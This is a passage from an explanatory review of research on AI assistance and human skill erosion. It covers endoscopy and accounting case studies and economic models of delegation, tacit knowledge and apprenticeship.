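Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted the colonoscopies in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

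| | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. The third figure suggests that they kept some of the benefit, but their later patients were older and had different complaints. After adjusting for such differences, Pedersen and colleagues found almost no change between the first and last periods. The experienced doctors did not improve with the AI, and their performance showed no detectable decline afterwards.

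The Norwegian doctors had stopped using AI when the researchers retested them, while the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. Pedersen and colleagues think this may explain why their results differ, and that any loss of performance may fade once doctors stop using AI. That would fit a change in habits better than lasting skill erosion.

The Norwegian result doesn't refute the Polish one. Given its margin of error, a lasting loss as large as the Polish drop is unlikely among experienced doctors, but a loss half that size is quite possible. The study also left out polyps under 5 millimetres, which less attentive doctors may miss first. For the seven inexperienced doctors, the first and last periods were about 17 months apart on average. There was no control group, so they might have improved more in that time without AI. Three of the seven did 25 or fewer examinations in the last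 period.

A Japanese study by Okumura and colleagues followed doctors at a single centre for three years and found no decline in what they detected without AI. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial about the study, reports that doctors who already found adenomas in at least 25% of patients improved further, while weaker ones neither improved nor declined. Similarly, the senior patent lawyers' unaided work gained more from AI than the juniors' did. But doctors may improve over three years for many reasons, and the Japanese research team included developers of the AI system.

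Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, point out that doctors in the Japanese data found invasive cancer in 1.8% of examinations without AI but 0.7% of those with it. They suspect that the AI's markers draw doctors' attention to trivial growths at the expense of serious ones. In *Reply to Henry and East*, Okumura's team answers that the numbers were small, with 31 cancers against 16, and that the overall detection of advanced growths did not differ significantly. The dispute is about performance with AI, but it also matters for skill, because a doctor who copies the tool's priorities could learn to look for the wrong things.

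There is less evidence on trainees. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that doctors who had trained with AI did better in later independent work than those who had trained conventionally, but it compared only six doctors. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling in only one study, the Polish one.

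### Accountants who lost their software

The accountants worked without AI at an IT services firm whose software handled the accounts for fixed assets, such as buildings and machines that a business keeps for years. Accountants spread the cost of a fixed asset over its useful life. If a machine costs 50,000 euros and should last ten years, they record an expense of 5,000 euros each year. If the business sells the machine early, they have to work out its remaining value on the books. These rules are codified knowledge, so ordinary software can apply them.

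*Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2018) reports that managers decided to discontinue software their accountants used. According to iTnews' *AI and skillsets*, the accountants could not do the work without it, which caused serious problems for clients.

Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues (2023), in *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion*, explain the loss as a gradual process. As people rely more on software, they and their organisation become complacent. They pay less attention to what the software is doing, stop maintaining their own competence and check its results less carefully. Their skills then decline, which makes them rely on the software even more. Suppose an accountant used to notice when a machine was recorded with the wrong useful life. Once she stops checking, she loses practice, and eventually she couldn't find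 the mistake even if she looked.

Workers and their managers may not realise that skills are being lost, because the software produces correct accounts and the loss shows only when someone removes the software. In the case Rinta-Kahila (2024) recounts, the manager still thought the software very useful after its removal and attributed the trouble to complacency that had caught the team off guard.

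This is the clearest case of people being unable to do something their department once did, but it is a single firm, and the researchers had no test of the accountants' skills from before the software arrived. Over a decade, people who knew the manual method may have left and others may have joined who never learned it, which for the newcomers would be missed skill formation rather than skill loss. The firm would lack the skill either way, but the remedy differs because people usually relearn a forgotten skill faster than beginners learn it.

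Surveys can show how many workers worry that AI is making them worse at their jobs, but not whether it is. A survey of the accounting team a month before the software was removed would probably have found little worry, because nobody had noticed a problem. Workers can also worry without having lost any skill, or mistake a change in their duties for a loss of ability. In the short experiments, some people noticed that they had learned less with AI and others did not. Survey answers may help researchers decide whom to test, but they can't replace testing.

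### Why the three cases disagree

The table sets out the main differences.

| | Support agents | Endoscopists | Accountants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experience | Mixed, many beginners | 27.6 years on average | Over a decade with the software |
| What the tool did | Suggested replies | Marked possible polyps | Handled the accounts |
| Time without the tool | Minutes to hours | Certain days | Permanent |
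| Measure of unaided work | Length of chats | Patients with an adenoma found | Whether staff could do the work |
| Result | Faster than before the tool | Fewer found than before | Could not do it |

Many of the support agents were new, so almost any decent advice could make them better. The endoscopists were already skilled at spotting polyps, so they had little left to learn and a lot of skill to lose. Studies of experts are therefore more likely to find erosion, and studies of beginners to find learning, even if the tool affects everybody in the same way. The support study could detect missed skill formation better than most studies of beginners because it could compare agents with colleagues of similar experience who had no AI. But an agent who is quicker during an outage after three months with the tool has also had three more months of practice. Outages are rare, so the researchers had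 few such chats with which to separate the effect of the tool from the effect of practice.

The tools also left people with different amounts to do. Support agents still had to read the customer's problem and decide whether a suggestion made sense. The accounting software did the whole calculation, so its users got no practice. Endoscopists were in between. They still steered the instrument, judged what they saw and removed growths, but the AI took over some of the searching, which is the skill tested in the Polish study on days without AI.

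Whether the advice taught the worker anything probably matters most. A suggested reply is a worked example. The agent can read it, see why it might work, send it, find out within a minute how the customer responds, and reuse the wording when the tool is down. A box around a polyp shows the doctor where to look, but not how to search the next bowel. The Norwegian results fit this explanation, because the inexperienced doctors found more polyps with the AI but kept no clear benefit afterwards. The accountants saw only finished figures. They could have worked out the rules from them, but their daily work didn't require it.

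The studies also measured different things, which could explain some of the disagreement. The outage test timed the agents. A study that timed the endoscopists might have reported an improvement, because a doctor who searches less carefully usually finishes sooner. A study that checked whether the agents' answers during outages were right might have found less learning, or none.

With only three cases that differ in all these respects at once, we can't tell how much each difference contributes. Testing the same agents with two versions of the tool, one that suggests replies and one that answers customers without the agents, would help. If a company moved from the first version to the second, its tool would be much more like the accounting software, and the learning found during the outages of 2020 and 2021 would be a poor guide to what happened to its agents' skills.

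## Economic models of one worker's skill over time

Few studies follow workers long enough to show whether the output gained from AI outweighs the practice lost, so economists have built models of the problem. They write their assumptions about skill, practice and AI as equations, then work out what would follow over a whole career. These models can show that an outcome is possible and what it depends on, but not that the assumptions are true.

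### Output today

Caosun and Aral (2026), in *The Augmentation Trap*, consider one worker and one decision-maker, who may be the worker or a manager, and who chooses how much of the work to delegate to an AI. Output is

y = (1 − u)S + (α + βS − γu)u

Output is p, or y in the University of Duisburg-Essen's *The Augmentation Trap Model*, a short restatement. S is the worker's skill, measured as what the worker would produce without AI, and u is the share of the work delegated, from 0 to 1. The worker therefore produces (1 − u)S alone. α is help that needs no expertise from the user, and β is help that grows with the user's expertise. γ reduces the value of each further bit of delegation, because people hand over the easiest tasks first.

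The values of α and β describe a particular use of a tool, so the same tool can have different values in different uses. When a language model fills in report templates, α is high and β is low, and a senior partner gets little more out of it than a first-year associate. For client strategy, the same model is of little use alone, but a veteran who knows what to ask can get a lot from it.

Collecting the terms gives

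y = S + (α − (1 − β)S)u − γu²

Output today is highest where delegating slightly more adds nothing, which happens when α − (1 − β)S = 2γu. So the best share to delegate, and the gain over working without AI, are

u = (α − (1 − β)S) ÷ 2γ

gain = (α − (1 − β)S)² ÷ 4γ

as long as u lies between 0 and 1. Suppose α = 0.6 and γ = 0.5, and compare a weak worker (S = 0.2) with a strong one (S = 0.8), whose outputs differ by 0.6 without AI.

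| | Weak worker delegates | Weak worker gains | Strong worker delegates | Strong worker gains | Gap in output with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| β = 0.4 | 48% | 0.115 | 12% | 0.007 | 0.49 |
| β = 1.2 | 64% | 0.205 | 76% | 0.289 | 0.68 |

β determines who gains most. The tool narrows the gap when β is below 1, because it partly substitutes for skill, as in most of the short experiments, and widens it when β is above 1, because it complements skill. Nobody can lose from AI today in this model, because the gain is a square, which is never negative, and the decision-maker knows exactly what the tool is worth. The model therefore can't reproduce the losses of the consultants who accepted GPT-4's wrong answer, or of the struggling Kenyan business owners who did worse with AI advice.

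### How skill grows and fades

The model's rule for skill is

change in S per year = κ(1 − u)(S̄ − S) − κuS

where S̄ is the most skill the worker could ever reach and κ is the speed of learning and forgetting. The first part is learning from the work people still do themselves, which is faster when they have more left to learn. The second part is forgetting, which grows with the share they delegate. The rule simplifies to κ(S̄(1 − u) − S), so skill always moves towards S̄(1 − u). Somebody who delegates half of the work ends up with half of their potential.

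In most of Caosun and Aral's examples κ is 0.3, so the gap between a worker's skill and its long-run level halves every 2.3 years. If a fully skilled worker (S = S̄ = 1) starts delegating half of the work, skill falls to 0.87 after one year, 0.70 after three and 0.52 after ten. If the worker then stops using AI, skill recovers at the same rate.

Most of what follows depends on this rule, under which using AI can only reduce practice. The rule cannot account for the support agents who seem to have learned from suggested replies, or the senior lawyers who reviewed patents better after three months with a drafting tool. Caosun and Aral accept this and limit their results to uses in which AI replaces thinking instead of helping people learn.

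### Knowing adoption that ends in lower output

A decision-maker who looks ahead weighs today's gain against the skill that delegation will cost. How much the future counts depends on the discount rate, δ. At δ = 0.10, output a year from now is worth about 10% less than output today. In the simplest case, β = 1, the best choice becomes

u = (α − κS̄ ÷ (δ + κ)) ÷ 2γ

The new term is the value of lost practice. It equals 0.75 when S̄ = 1, γ = 1, κ = 0.3 and δ = 0.10, as in one of the paper's illustrations. If α = 1, a person who cared only about today would delegate 50% of the work, while one who looks ahead would delegate 12.5%.

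Even this cautious choice eventually lowers output. Output first jumps from 1 to 1.11, but as skill drifts down towards 0.875, output falls below its old level after about seven years and settles at 0.98. The decision-maker foresees this and adopts the tool anyway, because the seven years of higher output come first and the permanent loss is small and distant. The discounted value of all future output is 10.16 with the AI and 10 without it.

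Caosun and Aral call this steady-state loss. With these values, it happens when α is between 0.75 and 1.25. A weaker tool is not worth adopting, and a stronger one raises output permanently. Warning people about skill erosion may therefore change little, since the people in this example have already taken it into account.

### Short-sighted managers

The worker in that example made a reasonable trade. In the second result, a manager chooses for the worker. The manager expects to move on in a few years and so gives less weight to the worker's future skill. The table below applies the same formula to different decision-makers. Its last column shows the value of all future output, discounted at the worker's own rate of 10% a year.

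| Who decides | Share delegated | Output at first | Output in the long run | Value to the worker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody uses AI | 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 10.00 |
| Worker planning ten years ahead (δ = 0.10) | 12.5% | 1.11 | 0.98 | 10.16 |
| Manager planning three years ahead (δ = 0.33) | 26% | 1.19 | 0.93 | 9.97 |
| Manager who cares only about today | 50% | 1.25 | 0.75 | 8.75 |

Under either manager, the worker would be better off if the AI had never been introduced. Caosun and Aral call this the augmentation trap. When the manager has a shorter horizon, early results look better but final results are worse.

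How easily the trap arises depends on the parameter values. In the paper's main example (α = 0.8, β = 1.3), a manager with a three-year horizon delegates 26% of the work, while the worker would have chosen 14%, and the worker's skill settles at 0.75 instead of 0.86. Even so, the paper's formulas give the worker a lifetime value of 10.07 under the manager, which is below the 10.25 under the worker's own choice but slightly above the 10 without AI. The calculation treats all output as the worker's reward, whereas an employee on a fixed salary may feel the loss only later, when looking for the next job.

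Even a patient manager can cause the trap if the worker values skill for reasons the firm ignores. Caosun and Aral compare a software engineer in a city with many employers, whose coding ability can lead to other jobs, with one in a company town. In the example above, if the manager is as patient as the worker, AI leaves the worker worse off when skill is worth more than about a sixth as much outside the job as in it.

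In the model, workers who choose for themselves never fall into the trap, because they could always have refused the tool. Fudenberg and Levine (2026) dispute this kind of reasoning. In their model, a junior researcher chooses between a short project with an immediate reward and a long one with a larger, later reward. AI makes the short project more tempting and removes the learning from it. If resisting temptation takes effort, having AI available can leave the researcher worse off even if they don't use it. They also find cases in which AI leads the researcher to acquire more skill.

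Caosun and Aral suggest tying part of managers' pay to how their staff's skills develop over several years, much as companies already pay executives partly in shares they can't sell right away. Firms could also schedule regular work without AI, or have junior lawyers write their own analysis before they see the AI's version. Either practice would reduce output now, so a short-sighted manager is unlikely to adopt it voluntarily.

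### A lasting split between strong and weak workers

The third result arises when β is well below 1. Weaker workers then delegate most, lose skill, and so delegate even more. In Caosun and Aral's example, S̄ = 5, β = 0.3, α = 2.5 and γ = 1. If workers choose whatever maximises output today, a worker with a skill of 1 delegates 90% of the work, and their skill moves towards 5 × 0.1 = 0.5. A worker with a skill of 3 delegates 20%, and their skill moves towards 4. Everyone who starts above a skill of 1.67 eventually reaches 5 and stops using the AI, while everyone who starts below it ends with no skill and produces 1.5 by delegating everything.

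Early results would mislead an observer, because the AI narrows the gap between these two workers from 2 to 1.23 on the first day but widens it to 3.5 in the long run. Without AI, both would eventually have reached 5. When β is above 1, the feedback reverses. Skilled workers delegate more, lose some skill and then delegate less, so workers with the same potential end up alike.

However, the example depends on workers being short-sighted. The line at 1.67 comes from maximising today's output, although the paper lists a discount rate of 10% a year. At that rate, a worker with no skill who avoided the AI and learned the job would produce output worth 25 over time, against 15 from delegating everything. Delegating everything is worth more only at a discount rate above about 23%. So a lasting split is more plausible where bosses or deadlines force people to focus on this week than where beginners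 plan their own careers.

*The AI Skill Trap* reaches a similar split from a milder assumption, that learning slows only for workers who delegate heavily to AI. In one version, workers who combine a little AI with their own effort learn faster than they would without AI. Heavy delegators still end up with permanently low skill. New entrants are most at risk because they start with little skill and rely on AI from their first day.

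### Effort, and an AI that sometimes fails

The people in these models decide how much to delegate. Aouad, Lykouris and Zhong (2026), in *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes*, let workers decide how hard to try. A worker's input is

x = e + h(s, a)

where e is effort, s is skill, a is the help the AI gives, and h combines the last two, in the simplest case by adding them. More input means more output, with diminishing returns, and effort is unpleasant. The worker therefore aims for a certain input and uses effort only to fill whatever gap skill and AI leave. If the target is 10, a worker with 3 points of skill puts in 7 points of effort alone and 3 points with an AI worth 4. For a given level of skill, a better AI means less effort and never less output.

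But skill changes over time. Workers move up a level more often when they put in more effort, and drop a level at a steady rate. Suppose there are two skill levels, worth 0 and 4 points, the target output is 10, and output is the sum of the points from AI, skill and effort. With an AI worth 8 points, less skilled workers add 2 points of effort and produce 10, while skilled workers produce 12 with no effort. If half the workers are skilled, average output is 11. If the firm then buys an AI worth 10 points, less skilled workers no longer need to put in effort, so hardly any of them move up, while skilled workers keep dropping. Eventually almost all workers are less skilled and average output is close to 10, even though the new AI raised a skilled worker's output to 14.

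This is a form of Simpson's paradox, in which every group improves but the overall average falls because people move into the worse group. It happens only when skills fade quickly, so Aouad and colleagues think it is more likely for advanced skills that people have just learned than for basic ones. An AI that added 15 points would lift everybody above the old average, so the fall may last only until the technology improves.

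Unreliable AI can lower output even if nobody's skill changes. Suppose a finished job is worth 1, doing it takes effort the worker values at 0.3, and the worker must decide whether to do it before knowing if the AI has succeeded. If the AI succeeds 69% of the time, the worker does the job, because doing it is worth 0.70 to them and trusting the AI is worth 0.69. Output is then 1. If the AI succeeds 71% of the time, the worker trusts it and is marginally better off, but average output drops to 0.71, a loss of almost a third for the employer.

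Workers who can tell when the AI has failed avoid this loss of skill. Aouad and colleagues assume that skilled workers are better at spotting failures, so these workers step in when it matters and get more practice. Beginners can't tell good output from bad, so they may accept all of it and get no practice. Over time the workforce can divide into a skilled group and an unskilled group, with few people in between. Skilled workers keep their skill in this model because they can catch the AI's mistakes, whereas in Caosun and Aral's model they keep it because the AI helps them little. The division is also less final than in Caosun and Aral's model, since an individual can still move from one group to the other.

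### Keeping people who can take over

*Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) models a firm whose AI does a task better than its workers but sometimes fails, leaving them to do it alone. The firm chooses how much to involve workers while the AI is working. Involving them lowers output now, because they are worse at the task, but it maintains the skill that the firm will need when the AI fails.

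The model separates two kinds of progress, capability (how good the AI's work is when it functions) and reliability (how often it functions). Workers learn partly by handling failures, so a more reliable AI gives them less practice. The involvement that just keeps skill constant is

erosion rate ÷ (learning rate × failure rate + erosion rate)

In one of the paper's illustrations, the rate of skill erosion is 0.3 and the rate of learning is 0.5. At those rates, firms must involve workers in 57% of the work if the AI fails 45% of the time, and in 92% if it fails 5% of the time. Greater reliability also gives firms less reason to pay for practice, because they need the skill less often.

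If workers can't leave, the firm involves the least skilled workers the most. They have the furthest to go, so they learn fastest, and raising their skill adds least to the wage bill. The firm stops once they are good enough to take over in an emergency. In the lasting split, by contrast, the weakest workers lose the most practice.

If workers can change employers, they prefer jobs that build valuable skills, and firms with standard pay scales can use such jobs to attract them. This favours workers just below the AI's level, whose involvement reduces output only slightly and whose extra skill is worth most to other employers. But firms also know that workers take their training with them when they leave. When workers pay little attention to the skills a job builds, firms that could lose them train them less than a firm whose workers could not leave. Two identical firms may even choose different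 strategies, one training workers and the other hiring them afterwards. In one example, the firm that hires trained workers earns more per worker, 7.73 against 7.47.

This model assumes that workers who are at least as good as the AI never lose skill, however little they practise, which seems too optimistic. If the decline among the Polish endoscopists was real skill loss, experts need practice as well.

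### If the AI is always at hand

Losing unaided skill may not matter if people will always have the AI. Only their performance with it would then count, and an unaided test would measure a situation that never arises. The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers gave this view its best-known defence in 1998, when they argued that a tool can be part of a person's mind. According to *Doom Researching* (2026), Clark has since extended the idea to generative AI, though he warns people to be discerning about what they let it replace.

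If α − γ is greater than S̄, the AI alone produces more than the worker ever could. In Caosun and Aral's model, the worker then delegates everything and loses all skill, but output is permanently higher. Their examples are data entry and standard letters. As AI improves, α rises, so more work should fall into this category each year.

People also point to calculators, which improved students' skills according to reviews of 79 and 54 classroom studies cited in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*. The reviews are evidence that a tool need not erode skill, but they don't show that losing skill is harmless. A calculator also leaves the student to decide what to calculate, whereas a chatbot can take over the whole problem.

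One reply is that somebody has to catch the AI's mistakes. Brookings argues that users often can't tell whether a task is beyond the AI, and that judging this takes the expertise that is at risk. Suppose an AI gets 95% of cases right. A checker who spots 80% of its errors raises that to 99%, while one who spots 10% raises it only to 95.5%. If the AI gets 99% right, the gap between the two checkers shrinks from 3.5 percentage points to 0.7. Better AI therefore weakens this reply, except where a single error has serious consequences. The reply also applies only to the skills needed for checking. According to Singh and colleagues, AI wrote about three-quarters of Google's new code by 2026, and engineers approved it. Those engineers need to read code well but may not need to write it quickly.

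Outages are a second reason to keep skill, though they have little effect on average output. If the AI is down 1% of the time, a worker who scores 0.8 alone produces only 0.005 more on average than one who scores 0.3. But a small average loss can mean a very bad day in a hospital, and the accountants whose firm withdrew their software could not wait for it to come back. Still, a few people who practise regularly may be enough to cover an outage, and a second AI supplier may be cheaper than keeping either a few workers or all of them in practice. Outages are therefore a better argument for keeping the skill somewhere in an organisation than for keeping it in every worker.

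Changing jobs matters more to the individual. A new employer may use a different tool, forbid AI for confidential work or test applicants without it, and someone who can work without AI can more easily refuse a bad offer. Skill is less useful for this if every employer has the same excellent AI. Its value would then depend on how pay changes when everybody has the tool, which a model of one worker can't show.

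So the objection is strongest for routine work in which mistakes do little harm and the AI outperforms every worker, and much weaker for a radiologist or for a trainee with forty years of job changes ahead.

### What researchers have measured

Caosun and Aral have tested one part of their model against data. They estimated β by using O\*NET, an American database of occupations, to rate how much judgement each occupation requires. Among the experiments they could classify, the rating separated the three in which weaker workers gained more from the two in which stronger workers did. This is encouraging but limited evidence, because a random ranking of five studies would put those two on top one time in ten. The test also doesn't measure skill over time. Nobody has a direct measure of α, and β may fall as people get used to a tool and stop checking it.

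The speed of forgetting, κ, is the most important unknown, and 0.3 is only an illustration. At that speed, a doctor who left the entire search for polyps to an AI would lose about 7% of their skill in three months. The Polish doctors' detection rate fell by about a fifth over roughly that time, even though they still worked without AI on some days. Either skill fades at least three times as fast as in the examples, or much of that fall had causes other than lost skill.

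Aouad and colleagues assume that people ignore the future when they use AI, and cite a survey of attitudes in support. Better evidence comes from an experiment by Poulidis and colleagues in which, according to Singh and colleagues, learners asked for too much help even when they understood the long-term harm. Aouad and colleagues also show that their paradoxes can still occur if workers plan ahead. Nobody has estimated how fast effort builds skill in their model, or the learning and erosion rates in the fallback model.

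Firms could measure much of this themselves. Singh and colleagues suggest taking the AI's failure rate from logs and each worker's skill from tasks set aside to be done without AI. Caosun and Aral propose two experiments. The first resembles the ideal study of skill erosion, except that the firm would randomly vary how heavily people use AI and repeat the unaided test every six months to estimate κ. In the second, some managers would get short-term bonuses and others multi-year targets. If staff whose managers had short-term bonuses delegated more to AI and lost more skill, that would be the first direct evidence for the augmentation trap.

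## Economic theories of tacit knowledge and AI

Caosun and Aral's model doesn't explain why β, the help that grows with the user's expertise, should be high or low. The answer depends largely on tacit knowledge, about which there are two views.

On the substitute view, an AI trained on experts' work captures part of their tacit knowledge and passes it to novices, who then need less experience. On the complement view, tacit knowledge allows a person to direct the AI, check its work and correct it, so experience becomes more valuable.

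### Polanyi's paradox

Autor coined the term "Polanyi's paradox" for how tacit knowledge limits what can be programmed. People can crack an egg on the rim of a bowl, recognise a bird from a glimpse or write a persuasive paragraph without being able to explain the rules to an engineer.

He used the paradox to explain a change in the American job market. Much of the codified work that computers took over was in the middle of the pay scale, where sales, office, production and machine-operating jobs fell from 60% of employment in 1979 to 46% in 2012. The work that remained was at the top, where managers and professionals rely on intuition and persuasion, and at the bottom, where cleaners, cooks and carers rely on adapting to the situation and dealing with people. Tacit knowledge didn't guarantee good pay, because many people can have the same tacit skill. Cleaning an unfamiliar room is hard for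 a machine, but so many people can do it that the pay stays low.

Autor also explained why a machine can raise the value of the work it can't do. Suppose a report needs a calculation and a judgement, and is worthless if either is wrong. If the calculation is right half the time, improving the judgement from 80% to 90% reliability raises the share of good reports from 40% to 45%. If a computer gets the calculation right 99% of the time, the same improvement raises the share from 79% to 89%, so better judgement is worth about twice as much.

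This argument holds only while the machine can't supply the judgement too. Autor noted that computer scientists were trying to get round Polanyi's paradox by building machines that learn from human examples and infer rules nobody has written down. In 2014 he thought automating judgement and common sense was still immensely difficult. Chatbots have since learned to write persuasive paragraphs from human examples.

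### Substitute or complement

The engineers who designed the bread-making machine had to learn kneading from a baker before they could build a machine to do it. With a machine that learns from examples, such as the customer support tool, engineers can skip that step. In a working paper described in IESE's *AI's economic impact may lie in codifying organizational knowledge* (2026), Martin Beraja and Eduard Talamàs argue that a full measure of AI's economic impact should include how much it expands the knowledge that companies can codify and share.

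"Codify" has an unusual meaning here, because the support tool contains no rule book that an agent could read. Its knowledge is still tacit because nobody can state it, but a firm can give every agent a copy, which it could never do with a master baker's skill. Copying this knowledge is enough to narrow the gap in output between agents. Once weaker agents had the tool, their messages became more like those of the best agents, as the substitute view predicts.

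On the complement view, today's gains come mainly from people who developed their judgement before AI existed. According to Brookings, they know what to ask, what a good answer looks like and where a confident answer is likely to be wrong. Brookings accepts that AI narrows gaps in work that mostly involves finding existing answers, but expects it to widen gaps in work that requires decisions under real uncertainty, such as treating a patient with unusual symptoms.

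| | Substitute view | Complement view |
|---|---|---|
| Value of β | Below 1 | Above 1 |
| Productivity gap with AI | Narrows | Widens |
| Value of experience | Falls | Rises |
| Studies that fit | Writers, support agents, Argentine adults | Kenyan business owners, telemarketers, senior patent lawyers reviewing without AI |

Most of the studies fit the substitute view, but several of their tasks left little room for tacit knowledge. The evidence from support agents is stronger because they were doing their real jobs. The best of them got no faster, though they should have gained the most if experience had helped them get more out of the tool.

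The evidence for the complement view is thinner. Brookings relies on the 19-point drop among consultants who used GPT-4 on the brand case, and argues that they lacked the expertise to notice the mistakes. But the drop is an average for everyone who had the tool, so it doesn't show that consultants with more expertise did better. The Kenyan business owners are better evidence, since those whose businesses were already doing well chose better from similar advice. The senior lawyers' gains are also relevant, although the difference between seniors and juniors was well within the margin of error.

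Both views can be right about different parts of the same job. A claims assessor might no longer need to remember the rules on water damage but still need to sense when a customer is hiding something. How the assessor's pay changes then depends on which part the AI takes over.

### Pay when AI takes the easy or the hard tasks

Autor and Thompson (2025), in *Expertise*, treat a job as a bundle of tasks that the same person has to do. Bundles can be hard to break up. For example, most professionals file their own travel expenses because only the traveller knows what each receipt was for. In their theory, expertise is the ability to do a particular task, and people can do any task at or below their own level of expertise but none above it. Expertise therefore earns higher pay and keeps people with less of it out of the job.

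If a machine takes over a job's hardest tasks, less expert people can enter the job, and their competition pushes down inflation-adjusted hourly pay. If it takes over the easy tasks, workers spend more time on the hard ones, and pay rises. Autor and Thompson illustrate this with two kinds of clerk whose work was similarly exposed to computers.

| | Accounting clerks | Inventory clerks |
|---|---|---|
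| Tasks computers mostly took over | Easier ones, such as basic bookkeeping | Harder ones, such as checking stock against price rules |
| Tasks that remained | Solving problems and making decisions | Counting, stocking and weighing |
| Jobs, 1980 to 2018 | 1.62 million to 1.11 million | 0.54 million to 1.48 million |
| Pay, 1980 to 2018 | $13.07 to $18.17 | $14.30 to $12.43 |

Accounting clerks earned less than inventory clerks at the start and almost 50% more than them at the end, but there were about a third fewer accounting clerks. Counting the tasks that computers could do would not have revealed this difference. Lecture slides from MIT (2026) illustrate the same point with an imaginary job that loses a quarter of its tasks. Productivity rises whichever tasks it loses, but losing expert tasks raises employment while pay stays flat or falls, and losing inexpert tasks raises pay while employment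 stays flat or falls.

Removing easy tasks doesn't by itself explain the fall in the number of accounting clerks, because anybody who could already do the hard tasks would still be qualified. Jobs also gain tasks, and new expert tasks make a job harder to enter. Autor and Thompson acknowledge another possibility, that the remaining clerks became so productive that the economy needed fewer of them.

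They tested the theory on 303 American occupations. They scored a task as more expert if its official description used more words that are rare in ordinary English but typical of one field, such as engineering or plumbing. They then compared job descriptions from 1977 and 2018 to see which tasks had disappeared and which were new. Relative pay fell and employment rose in occupations that lost expert tasks or gained inexpert ones, while the reverse happened in occupations that lost inexpert tasks or gained expert ones.

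This is good evidence that the kind of task matters as well as the number, but the measure may overlook tacit knowledge. For example, "calms angry customers" contains no rare words, but doing it well takes a lot of skill. In most of those years, computers also took over tasks that somebody could spell out, and in the main version of the theory they take over less expert tasks before more expert ones. AI that learns from examples needn't follow that order, and can draft a contract before it can tidy a stockroom.

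If AI supplies what the best support agents know, the theory predicts that more people can do the job and the best agents lose their pay premium, even if nobody loses any skill. If AI drafts routine clauses and leaves the legal judgement to lawyers, their pay should rise. Autor and Thompson (2026) add in *Beyond Job Displacement* that the same technology can make some elite jobs harder to enter while opening other jobs to more people.

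The theory also suggests that skill erosion hurts workers most when they lose skills that computers have not replaced. An inventory clerk who forgot the price rules lost little, because computers had already made that knowledge worthless, but an accounting clerk who lost the ability to solve problems would have lost the skill they were paid for. Beginners in jobs like the accounting clerk's have a different problem, because the easy tasks that computers took over may be the ones they would have learned from.

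### Learning beside an expert

Beginners have long done routine work for experts in exchange for learning how the experts handle the rest. Emanuel and colleagues found that young software engineers who worked in the same place as experienced engineers got more feedback and later wrote better code.

Enrique Ide, an economist at IESE Business School, models what happens when machines take over routine work. Everyone works for two periods, first as a novice and then as an expert. Experts need novices to work for them, and each novice ends up as skilled as the expert they worked for. Suppose there are as many experts as novices, and each working expert takes on 1.7 novices on average. Then the best 59% of experts (1 ÷ 1.7) can employ every novice. The weaker experts train nobody, so their methods disappear and the economy grows as each generation becomes more skilled than the last.

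Now suppose machines take over some of the routine tasks, so that each expert needs only 1.2 novices. Employing every novice then takes the best 83% of experts (1 ÷ 1.2). Every novice still has a job, does routine work and learns from an expert, but more of them learn from mediocre experts, so the best methods spread more slowly.

Output still jumps at first, because machines do the automated tasks better than novices did, and because weaker experts who had nobody to work for them can now produce something. After *t* periods, output compared with what it would have been without the new machines is

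(m ÷ h)^Δ × r^(θ(t + 1) − 1)

where m ÷ h is how much better machines are than novices, Δ is the amount of work newly automated, and r is the number of novices per expert afterwards as a share of the number before. θ measures how far the very best experts stand above the rest. In Ide's charts, machines are twice as good as novices, Δ and θ are both 0.5, and r is 1.2 ÷ 1.7, or about 0.71.

| Periods since automation | Output compared with no new automation |
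|---|---|
| 0 | +68% |
| 1 | +41% |
| 2 | +19% |
| 3 | about the same |
| 4 | −16% |
| 5 | −30% |

A period is about ten years, judging by how much the charts discount the future. The economy is therefore ahead for about thirty years and behind from then on, because annual growth has dropped from 2.7% to 0.9%. Even with later output discounted at about 4% a year, total output from the start is worth about a sixth less than it would have been, before counting the cost of the machines. These numbers illustrate the mechanism and are not forecasts.

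The best experts adopt the machines even though novices then lose the chance to learn from them. Novices would pay to work beside these experts, but they have no money and can't borrow against knowledge that a lender can neither check nor repossess. They can offer only their labour, and wages can't go below zero. The expert therefore compares the machine with the novice's current work and ignores much of the value of what the novice would have learned.

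An earlier version of Ide's paper estimated the effect for the United States, as summarised in AEI's *Learning by Doing* (2025). Automating 5% of entry-level tasks would slow annual growth by about 0.05 percentage points, and automating 30% would slow it by more than 0.3 points. Over a century, output would end up 20% lower than without AI automation. AEI, a think tank, replies that a century is a very long time, that nobody can predict how firms will adopt AI, and that skill requirements are always changing. These are good reasons to distrust the 20% estimate, but they don't disprove the mechanism. They also mean we might not notice the slowdown, since 0.05 points a year would be hard to see in economic data for decades. The latest version of Ide's paper, from June 2026, concentrates on the mechanism.

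The result can also reverse within the model. If AI saves experts enough supervision time to run more projects, the best ones may take on more novices, and growth speeds up. Technology that creates new work for novices has the same effect, and automating chores that teach nothing does no harm. The outcome depends on whether AI moves novices towards the best experts or away from them. Economists have little systematic evidence on this, because data on how many juniors firms employ don't show whom they learn from.

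The model simplifies heavily. Real novices don't inherit a mentor's skill exactly, and they also learn from practice, books and each other. Most importantly, the model's machines only do routine tasks, so it leaves out the possibility that AI itself has tacit knowledge.

Brookings has a simpler concern, that firms will hire too few juniors. Each firm saves money by letting AI do routine drafting and analysis, and may expect to hire experienced people later. If every firm in an industry does this, nobody trains those people. No firm can solve the problem alone, so Brookings thinks industry associations, licensing bodies and governments should address it.

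### The shared stock of knowledge

In Ide's model, novices learn from one person, but people also rely on a stock of knowledge that thousands of others have built up. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) models how AI could deplete that stock.

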